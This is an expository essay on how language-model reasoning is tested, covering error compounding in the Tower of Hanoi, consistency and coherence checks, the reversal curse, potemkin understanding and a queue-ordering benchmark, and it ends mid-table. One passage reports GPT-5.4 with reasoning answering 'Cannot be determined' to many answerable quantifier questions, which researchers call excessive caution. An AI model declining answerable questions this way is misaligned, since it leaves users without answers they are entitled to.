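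To move n discs in the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves all but the largest out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Even very reliable solvers will fail at this if they have to list every move.

| Discs | Moves | Length at 10 tokens a move | Chance of no mistake at 99.9% per move | At 99.99% per move |
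|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0% | 4% |

A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs but almost always fail with twelve. On a graph, this looks like a collapse, but the solver's accuracy on each move is the same, so failure on a long puzzle does not by itself show that an ability is missing.

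Experimenters can test whether slips explain the failures by checking where the mistakes fall. At 99.9% reliability per move, about 10% of attempts should go wrong in the first 100 moves, however many discs there are. If a model usually completes all 127 moves for seven discs but nearly always goes wrong before move 100 with ten, a constant rate of slips can't explain the difference. There must be another cause, such as losing track of the plan. An experimenter could also set up a position from the middle of the puzzle and ask the model for the next move.

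Critics of *The Illusion of Thinking* objected that some of the answers were too long for the models' output limits. This objection is strong for fifteen discs but weak for seven. A model can also run out of space earlier than the table suggests, because its chain of thought uses tokens before the answer begins. Experimenters can avoid the length problem by accepting a short program that prints the moves, but this changes the test, since a model may have memorized the standard program without being able to carry out its steps.

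Another objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another pair's partner unless their own is present. Six pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. A model that points this out is right, but a program that checks for a valid list of moves will mark it wrong. Results on such puzzles are therefore not evidence of a collapse.

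These objections weaken the argument from low scores on the largest puzzles, but they cannot explain failures on solvable puzzles with short answers. Answers in *DecompSR* are only a word or two long, so their length cannot explain why accuracy falls, although the problem of unstated distances does affect those results.

Newer models can carry out long sequences of dependent steps in some settings, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. A player of those games sees the result of each action and can correct mistakes. A model that writes out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without seeing the pegs gets no such feedback, so Astra's success in the games does not show how well it would do on a long list of unchecked moves.

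Whether slips count against reasoning also depends on the definition. *What is AI reasoning?* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026) defines reasoning as a process of exact rule application. By that standard, an attempt with one illegal move is not valid reasoning from start to finish. But this applies only to that attempt, and a solver that completes a third of its attempts at ten discs still has a method that works.

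### Longer problems and more complex ones

*Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring reasoning by complexity out-of-distribution generalisation. A model has this ability if it maintains its performance on problems whose simplest solutions are more complex than any solution in its training data.

One example is converting Roman numerals. A model might remember that IV is 4 and XX is 20. To convert LXXXIX, it has to split the numeral into L, XXX and IX, convert each and add 50 + 30 + 9 to get 89. If it has only seen short numerals, it has to build a longer solution than any it has learned from.

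This differs from systematicity, in which the number of parts to recombine stays small, and from productivity, which concerns the length of the input or output. A long input can be an easy problem if it is just a row of identical letters, while a short logic puzzle may need many steps. Samiei and colleagues argue that more training data alone will never be enough, because someone can always devise a problem with a more complex solution.

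They base their formal definition on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No general method can calculate this length, so in practice they suggest counting features such as objects, relations or reasoning steps. The choice of measure affects how much more complex one puzzle is judged to be than another. Increasing the Tower of Hanoi from seven discs to fifteen raises the number of moves needed from 127 to 32,767, but hardly changes the length of the shortest program that prints them.

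Their standard is also too strict if it requires a model to maintain the same score, because occasional slips alone lower scores on longer solutions. A fairer standard would be whether accuracy falls faster than the error rate on single steps predicts. Applying it would still require knowing what was in the training data, which outsiders rarely know for commercial models.

### Effects that should multiply

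Sometimes a mathematical rule determines how the answers to the parts should combine, so an experimenter can compare a model's answer about the whole with its own answers about the parts. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions about cause and effect.

They use a quantity called the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the chance that an effect happens with its cause and would not happen without it. If the cause can only promote the effect and never prevent it, then

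PNS = P(effect | do(cause)) − P(effect | do(no cause))

where "do" means that someone brings the situation about instead of merely observing it.

Their test is a word problem about a party where the host hands out candies. In a smaller version, Xinyu's mood affects Celine's, and Celine's affects Yasmin's:

Xinyu → Celine → Yasmin

Celine is happy if Xinyu is happy or if Celine gets enough candies, which has a 40% chance. Yasmin is happy if Celine is happy or if Yasmin gets enough candies, which has a 50% chance regardless of whether Celine gets enough.

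1. If we make Xinyu happy, Celine is certain to be happy. If we make Xinyu unhappy, Celine has a 40% chance. The effect of Xinyu on Celine is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
2. In the same way, the effect of Celine on Yasmin is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
3. The effect of Xinyu on Yasmin, composed from these parts, is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
4. We can also calculate it directly. If Xinyu is happy, so is Yasmin. If Xinyu is unhappy, Yasmin is happy whenever Celine is (0.4) and in half of the remaining cases (0.3), which makes 0.7. The effect is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

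The two results agree because Xinyu can influence Yasmin only through Celine. Maasch and colleagues prove that the PNS multiplies in this way along any graph with such bottlenecks, provided no cause ever prevents its effect and no hidden factor influences both the cause and the effect.

They distinguish external validity, or agreement with the correct value, from internal consistency, or agreement among the model's own estimates. A model that estimated the three effects at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 would be consistent but wrong, because it would have misjudged the strength of one link but combined the links correctly. A model that estimated them at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 would be right about both links but wrong about the whole. An ordinary score would not show this difference.

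The real test has eight people, and all of Xinyu's influence on Yasmin passes through Celine and then Daphne. This gives four ways to calculate the overall effect, one direct and three that multiply the effects of intermediate steps. The models only answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether Celine would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of the candies, and the researchers calculate the effects from many such answers. They made 1,000 estimates of each effect and counted a model as valid if at least 90% of the estimates were within 10% of the correct value.

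Of the seven models, only o1 was both valid and consistent. The others never accurately estimated Xinyu's overall effect on Yasmin. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o was accurate in at most 3% of its estimates of any effect. When the prompt included two worked examples with written reasoning, its average accuracy rose above 77% for the separate parts and above 95% for the products of its parts, but stayed at 0% for the overall effect.

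GPT-4o's answers about nearby people contained enough information to work out Xinyu's effect on Yasmin, but its answers to the direct question did not reflect that information. Maasch and colleagues compare the model to a student who passes a quiz mostly by memory and doesn't notice that two questions are equivalent. In some answers, GPT-4o followed part of the chain of influence and ignored the rest of the graph. In others, it left out one of the people who affect Daphne or Yasmin, or drew a conclusion that did not follow.

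GPT-4o seems to fail systematically on the long chain, since none of its 1,000 estimates of the overall effect were within the limit. Slips may explain part of the failure, because a question about Xinyu and Yasmin takes more steps than one about Daphne and Yasmin. The scoring is also stricter for the overall effect. In the small graph, an estimate that is 0.05 too low is 8% off for an effect of 0.6, which passes, but 17% off for an effect of 0.3, which fails. Still, mistakes of that size would leave at least some estimates within the limit.

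This was one small puzzle, and o1, which solved it, dates from 2024. Maasch and colleagues present it as a demonstration and regard success as necessary but not sufficient for reasoning. On their project page, they offer a program that generates larger graphs about invented worlds, and they urge others to try these on newer reasoning models. Some of the Llama models' errors came from poor handling of numbers. Some versions need no numbers, and a model that did much better on those than on the others would probably have the same weakness.

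## Experiments that check a model's answers against each other

Maasch and colleagues knew the correct probabilities for their party puzzle, so they could tell whether a consistent model was also right. Many questions have no answer key, because they are about the future or their answers are too hard for people to check. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) show how to find mistakes without one in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one forecast must be wrong, although nobody can tell which before the tournament.

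A model can be very skilled and still contradict itself occasionally. Leela Chess Zero, one of the systems tested, plays chess better than any person. It scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so its score should stay the same. In 0.6% of 200,000 positions, Leela's scores for copies of the same position differed by more than 0.25.

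Consistency is evidence of reasoning because a system that answers from a single picture of the situation should give answers that fit together, while one that reacts to the wording of each question probably won't. Consistent answers can still be wrong, for example if the system has the order of a whole queue reversed.

Researchers use the word "consistency" for at least four things:

- Repeatability: a model gives the same answer when someone repeats a question. A model that always picks the most probable token will nearly always manage this, whether or not it reasons.
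- Logical agreement: a model's answers to related questions do not contradict each other.
- Probabilistic coherence: a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability.
- Agreement between explanation and use: a model that can define a concept also applies it as defined.

### Yes-or-no questions

The simplest constraint is negation. A model that accepts a statement should reject its opposite. Transitivity links three statements. If a model accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal, it should also accept that a golden retriever is a mammal, an example used in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026).

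Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of five questions each. One base question is whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that if it is raining, the ground is wet. Another version replaces the if-then rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which means the same. Others add a double negative, ask the opposite question or change the grammar.

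| | Base question correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The second column, which Gu and Chen call consistency, is a stricter measure of accuracy, because a family counts only if all five answers are right. If GPT-5.4-mini had got 98.9% of every kind of question right, with independent errors, it would have passed about 95% of families. It passed far fewer, so the new versions must be harder for it, and contrapositives were the hardest.

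Some of the double negatives are also ambiguous. The logical answer to "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" is yes. But in ordinary English, people use "Is it not the case that…?" to ask for agreement, so a reader could take the question to mean "Isn't the ground dry?" and answer no. Of the families built on nested negatives, GPT-5.4 passed only 50% without reasoning but 94% with high reasoning, so it can usually find the intended reading and work through it.

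But reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. The model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, all incorrectly according to the answer key. Gu and Chen describe this as excessive caution. The caution may be justified if some of the questions involve inferring "some" from "all", because in modern logic "all unicorns have horns" is true when there are no unicorns, but "some unicorns have horns" is false. On the other categories of question combined, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

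### Probabilities and sure losses

Probabilities have to satisfy more exact constraints than yes-or-no answers.

| Rule | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 for rain, 0.50 for no rain |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.50 for winning the cup, 0.40 for surviving the group stage |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.50 for A, 0.40 for B given A, 0.30 for both |

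We can show what is wrong with the first example by turning it into a bet, where each probability is the price the model would pay for a ticket worth 1.00 if the event happens.

1. The model buys a ticket on rain for 0.60 and a ticket on no rain for 0.50, so it pays 1.10.
2. Exactly one of the tickets wins, so the model gets back 1.00.
3. It loses 0.10 whatever the weather.

If the two prices added up to 0.90, a trader could buy both tickets from the model and make a guaranteed profit of 0.10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

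*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) records only whether a Dutch book exists, since a trader could increase any sure profit by raising the stakes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues consider this too strict, because an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next still has value. They instead measure the size of the guaranteed profit, and count a failure only when it is at least as large as it would be if two probabilities that should total 1 were 0.50 and 0.60. Their formula gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1, so probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 count as more than five times as bad, although their total is also off by 0.10.

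Fluri and colleagues had earlier asked GPT-4 for forecasts about events years away. In 10.9% of pairs, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. It violated Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A), in 58.8% of cases. These rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers took the square root of the error for Bayes' rule, so a gap of just over 0.04 between the two sides counted as a violation.

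Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini on questions from forecasting websites. It failed 58% of the negation checks and 41% of the conditional-probability checks. It also failed 56% of the checks that only reworded a question, so its forecasts apparently varied a lot even when the meaning stayed the same, and negation itself seems to have added little difficulty.

Some of this movement may be random, because a model that samples its tokens can give different answers to the same question. Suppose its forecasts are coherent on average and near 50%, but each varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The forecasts for an event and its opposite would then add up to at least 10 points more or less than 100% about 16% of the time. For that to happen 58% of the time, the standard deviation would have to be about 13 points. Repeating each question would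 show whether the answers vary that much. Fluri and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large violations in their rewording test.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models on forecasts of share returns. They gave each model 60 days of past returns, then asked in separate sessions for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a moderate fall and 38.33% to a moderate rise, but 81.67% to the range covering both, instead of their sum, 78.33%.

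Andrews and Sarkar's score is the largest profit a trader could guarantee per unit staked. It also equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest adjustment to any one of them. The average score was about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. They scored each set of answers without averaging repeated answers, so these figures include random variation.

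The prompt also affected coherence. Adding a news headline about the company made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Every question about that company on that day came with the same headline, so new information can't explain the contradictions. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence about tenfold. Including a count of how many past returns fell in each range reduced incoherence, but instructing the model to do the counting increased it. Coherence in one setting is therefore poor evidence of coherence in another.

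More coherent models also tended to be more accurate in this study, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that the relationship depended on the check. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Violations of the conditional-probability rule correlated with this error at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, respectively. Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and better models may just be both more coherent and more accurate.

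### Consistency without better reasoning

Developers can make a model more consistent without improving its reasoning. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.60 for rain and 0.50 for no rain, a simple program could change these to 0.55 and 0.45 so that they sum to 1, without using any information about the weather.

Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. This prompt reduced large negation errors from 10.9% to 2.9%, but errors on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules. The forecasts became more consistent on those rules, but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

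A model that answers 50% to everything passes every negation check, as Paleka and colleagues note. It fails the conditional-probability check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. An experimenter should therefore use many kinds of check, including some that the developer has not trained the model to pass.

Enforcing consistency can still be useful. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a program that compares a model's answers about a statement and its negation and asks further questions in selected cases. This improved the logic scores of both models tested, although the paper notes that consistent answers are not necessarily true. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) similarly notes that its explicit logical rules make the combined answers more consistent, but that the individual judgments being combined may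 still be wrong.

### The reversal curse

A model can also answer a question correctly but fail when the question is reversed. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the celebrity child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

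GPT-4 may have declined some of these questions to protect people's privacy, and nobody outside OpenAI knew what its training data contained. Berglund and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when a prompt gave the description, which came first in the training sentences, but it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time when a prompt gave the name. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, and neither did including examples of other facts in both orders.

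The reversal curse disappears or weakens under several conditions:

- The fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that a model that reads "A is B" there can infer "B is A" without difficulty.
- The training data contain the fact in both orders. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), this made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. The paper concludes that word order causes the curse, not a failure to understand inverse relations.
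- The model also trains on reversed text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reversed the training text but kept names and other chosen phrases intact. Their models did far better on reversed questions.
- The model does not learn only from left to right. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanks throughout a text, are less sensitive to the order of a fact.

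*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified network that stores associations in a table of numbers, with one block for forward questions and another for reverse questions. Training on forward facts alone leaves the reverse block at zero, so the correct answer to a reverse question scores no higher than a wrong one.

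A test also has to reverse facts correctly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the names is valid only if the relation changes to its inverse. For example, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise" becomes "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

The reversal curse is only weak evidence against reasoning. It shows that training a model on a fact in one direction does not ensure that it can recall the fact in the other. Most reasoning tests put the necessary facts in the prompt, where the curse does not apply. A model that fails to name Pfeiffer's son has not contradicted itself either. But success after training on both orders is not evidence for reasoning, because the model may have stored the fact twice. A model that can reason might work around the curse by listing famous actors and recalling each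 one's mother, which would be slow but real inference.

### Potemkin understanding

Teachers often ask students to define a concept to check whether they understand it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it that way and write haikus to match. A correct definition therefore rules out most human misunderstandings.

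"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a way of sorting examples into right and wrong ones. It calls a set of questions a keystone if any human interpretation that matches the correct one on those questions matches it everywhere, and no question in the set is unnecessary. A model has potemkin understanding if it matches the correct interpretation on a keystone but not everywhere. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

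Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example and 40% of those that asked it to edit one. The models also misjudged whether an example fit the concept in a little over a quarter of cases. The reported "potemkin rate" for this task is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 100%.

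These errors show that a model can define a concept correctly without being able to use it. It is less clear whether people would do much better. Mancoridis and colleagues describe some mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not give people the whole test. Some of the test items were online forum posts that experts had labelled for psychological biases, and readers could reasonably disagree with those labels.

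The researchers also tested whether the models were consistent. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32% of the time, while those of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini conflicted about 2% of the time or less. Yet DeepSeek-R1 misapplied concepts it had defined about as often as the other models did. The two measurements used different tasks, but together they suggest that DeepSeek-R1 was often wrong in a consistent way.

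In another test, each model wrote new questions, gave both correct answers and ones with a deliberate small mistake, and then marked them all. About a third of o3-mini's marks disagreed with whether the answer was meant to be correct. Mancoridis and colleagues treat such disagreements as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also overlook its own errors. But the count also includes cases where a model accidentally writes a right answer when asked for a wrong one, so the bound is less secure. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

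### When a model can be said to have beliefs

If a model's answers contradict each other, it is hard to say what it believes. Economists can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. They propose looking inside the network for something that marks sentences as true or false. To count as a belief, this representation should meet four standards, each a matter of degree:

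- Accuracy: it marks most sentences correctly on settled facts that the model should know.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together when a sentence is negated, reworded or joined to another.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

No standard is enough alone. Other researchers had trained probes that classified sentences as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that was merely correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence is also too weak, because a representation of what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be perfectly coherent without being a belief about the real world.

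To test whether a model uses a representation, an experimenter has to alter it. Suppose a model recommends a $50 record player over a $75 one because it is cheaper. If the experimenter changes the model's internal state so that it represents "75 is bigger than 50" as false, and the model uses that representation, it should start to recommend the $75 one.

People do not have perfectly coherent beliefs either. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that people are still coherent enough for talk of their beliefs to be useful, and that the same should apply to models. The degree of incoherence therefore matters. When Andrews and Sarkar's most coherent model gives an event a 60% chance, that number is a good guide to its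 answers to closely related questions, but the same number from their least coherent model may be a poor one.

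## One study that scores several criteria together

Most of the experiments described so far test one criterion at a time. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, test several with a single family of problems. They write problems that apply a simple rule to more and more people, and they word each problem in two ways. The second wording tests robustness and consistency, and a change of vocabulary tests transfer. A weakness in the questions largely prevents the longer problems from testing compositionality.

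### From 4 people to 1,024

Each problem describes people standing in a queue. A program writes it in five steps:

1. It picks n names and puts them in a random order.
2. It writes a sentence about each pair of neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". This takes n − 1 sentences.
3. It shuffles the sentences, and also a list of the names that stands above them.
4. It adds a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends of the queue.
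5. It writes a second version, in which it turns some of the sentences round, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles everything again.

With four people, a pair might look like this:

| Original | Reworded |
|---|---|
| Cal is in front of Dan. Amy is in front of Bob. Bob is in front of Cal. Is Amy in front of Dan? | Bob is behind Amy. Cal is in front of Dan. Cal is behind Bob. Is Amy in front of Dan? |

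The answer to both is yes. The program sets the order, so the right answer is always known, and the rule is the same for any queue length. Jiang and Zhai tested nine queue sizes, doubling from 4 people to 1,024, with 200 pairs at each size. The right answer is yes for half of the questions.

The six models in the main test had to answer almost immediately. Jiang and Zhai turned off extended reasoning in two Qwen models and set GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to minimal effort. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which are not reasoning models, could use only 20 tokens.

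### Scores for pairs of answers

Every pair of answers falls into one of three groups, and the scores are the shares of pairs in each:

- R: both answers are right.
- D: both are wrong.
- U: exactly one is right.

The three add up to 1. A pair with one right answer counts half towards ordinary accuracy, so

mean accuracy = R + U/2

The share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer twice, which Jiang and Zhai call invariance, is

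invariance = R + D

because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same answer.

With 1,024 people in the queue, GPT-4.1 answered both wordings correctly for 56.8% of the pairs (R), only one for 32.7% (U) and neither for 10.5% (D). Its mean accuracy was therefore 56.8 + 16.35, or about 73%, and its invariance was 67.3%. A model that was right in both wordings for about 73% of the queues and wrong in both for the rest would have the same accuracy but an invariance of 100%. With four people, GPT-4.1's mean accuracy was 98.3% and R was 97.0%, so between the shortest queues and the longest, R fell by 40 points and accuracy by only 25.

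High invariance is not always good, since a model that says yes to everything has an invariance of 100%. Jiang and Zhai therefore also report a version corrected for chance. If a model says yes to a share q of the prompts, and its two answers are otherwise unrelated, they will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The corrected score is

κ = (invariance − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

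which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had almost the same invariance (67.3% and 67.0%), but κ was 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.16 for GPT-5. Working backwards from the formula, GPT-4.1 must have given its more common answer about 63% of the time and GPT-5 about 73%, so more of GPT-5's agreement came from repeating one answer.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) had already scored answers across wordings in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They collected 328 paraphrases of statements about 38 kinds of fact and found that every model they tested was poor at giving the same answer across paraphrases. According to Jiang and Zhai, Elazar and colleagues also counted how often a model was right under every paraphrase. Jiang and Zhai extend this work by tracking such scores as the problems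 grow while the rule stays the same.

### What two similar averages hide

Over all nine sizes, GPT-5-mini got 70.0% of the original prompts right and 72.0% of the reworded ones. Models that wording affects to very different degrees could get these same two scores. R could be as high as 70%, if nearly all the right answers fell on the same queues, or as low as 42%, if they overlapped as little as possible. U could be anywhere from 2% to 58%. The matched pairs show that R was 54.6% and U was 32.9%.

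Of the 1,800 pairs, 278 went from right to wrong when the wording changed and 314 went from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancel, leaving a difference of 36 pairs, or 2 points. The usual way to check whether such a difference could be chance is McNemar's test. If b pairs change in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The formula excludes pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference between the two measurements. For GPT-5-mini the statistic is 35² / 592, or about 2.1, which is below the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level.

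The test only checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other, so this result does not mean that GPT-5-mini's answers were stable. *Say It Another Way* (2025) gives the same warning about a similar test. Adding the counts for both directions shows that GPT-5-mini's answer changed in 592 pairs, a third of the total.

Some of the 592 changes may be random rather than caused by the new wording. To estimate how many, Jiang and Zhai sent each original prompt a second time.

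| | Original right | Reworded right | Both right (R) | Same answer to both wordings | Same answer when the original is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 85.7% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 59.9% | 72.5% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% | 67.1% | 75.1% |
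| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

GPT-5-mini gave a different answer to about 25% of the repeated prompts, compared with 33% of the reworded ones, so perhaps three quarters of its changes would have happened without the rewording. GPT-4.1 changed its answer to only 3.6% of repeated prompts and 12.1% of reworded ones, so most of its changes seem to come from the wording. Jiang and Zhai call U the "presentation-dependent" share, which fits GPT-4.1 but not GPT-5-mini. This comparison is rough, because a model may be less certain about the reworded prompts, and Jiang and Zhai repeated only the originals.

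The smaller models also had trouble with short queues. When the queue grew from four people to eight, invariance fell from 85.5% to 69.0% for GPT-5-mini and from 95.0% to 79.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. With 128 people in the queue, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 still answered at least 94% of the original prompts correctly.

### Left and right

Jiang and Zhai then kept the same queues and replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right". GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original prompts fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. If a test used only one of these word pairs, the model that ranked higher would therefore depend on which pair it used. *FormInv* (2026) similarly found that the ranking of two models on restated mathematical theorems reversed depending on the kind of restatement.

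GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78% of the original left/right prompts, although yes was correct for only half. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it got about 99% of the questions right when the answer was yes and only about 43% when the answer was no. Random errors would be more evenly split. GPT-4.1 also did better on the reworded left/right prompts (83.8%) than on the originals, so its bias towards yes depends on the exact phrasing.

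Jiang and Zhai gave the Qwen models the full set of 31 vocabularies. Qwen3.5-27B did better with comparisons such as "older than" (87.2% on average) than with positions in a line (79.6%). It also scored 87.1% with an invented comparison, "more zorbic than". But no model did well with the invented directions "vorpward of" and "morpward of", even though the prompt stated that they were opposites. Accuracy on the reworded prompts was 54.6%, and κ was never above 0.03. One possible reason is that "more" and "than" already imply that zorbicness comes in degrees and that "less zorbic" is the opposite. This would be transfer to a new word in a familiar construction, which is less impressive than transfer to a new relation.

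Training on some relations did not reliably help with others. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers for six relations other than front/behind, including left/right. The model reached 100% on those six, but its invariance on front/behind was 56.6%, no better than before. Reinforcement learning on a different set of relations, none of them about places in a line, worked better and raised the model's accuracy on the original front/behind prompts from 55.6% to 81.2%. But κ was still below zero with 256 people or more.

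### Which part of the rewording matters

The reworded prompts differ from the originals in two ways, so Jiang and Zhai tested the changes separately. Again, shuffling the sentences alone changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. When they also turned every sentence round, accuracy fell by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and a further 11.2 for GPT-5. On Gu and Chen's yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4-mini similarly scored 26.3 points lower on the hardest logical rewording than on questions they had only put into the passive voice.

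Both models did worst when every sentence said "behind", so they may handle that phrase less well than "in front of". If mixing the two phrases were the main difficulty, the models should have done worst when only half the sentences were reversed.

Jiang and Zhai ran two more controls. The first added irrelevant sentences about people unconnected with the queue in question. GPT-5-mini's average barely changed, but 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Again, much of this is probably noise, since about 21% of its answers changed when Jiang and Zhai repeated the original prompts from this set. The second control used negated sentences such as "Bob is not in front of Amy". This lowered Qwen3.5-27B's invariance from 75.2% to 60.2%, but GPT-5's only from 92.9% to 90.0%. On its own, the negated sentence allows Amy and Bob to be side by side, so a model must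 also take into account the prompt's statement that the people stand in an order.

### More reasoning

These results describe quick answers. To find out what reasoning adds, Jiang and Zhai gave front/behind problems to GPT-5.4 at four levels of effort.

| Effort | Original right, 4 to 1,024 people | Reworded right | Same answer to both | Original right, 2,048 people | Reworded right | Same answer to both |
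|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

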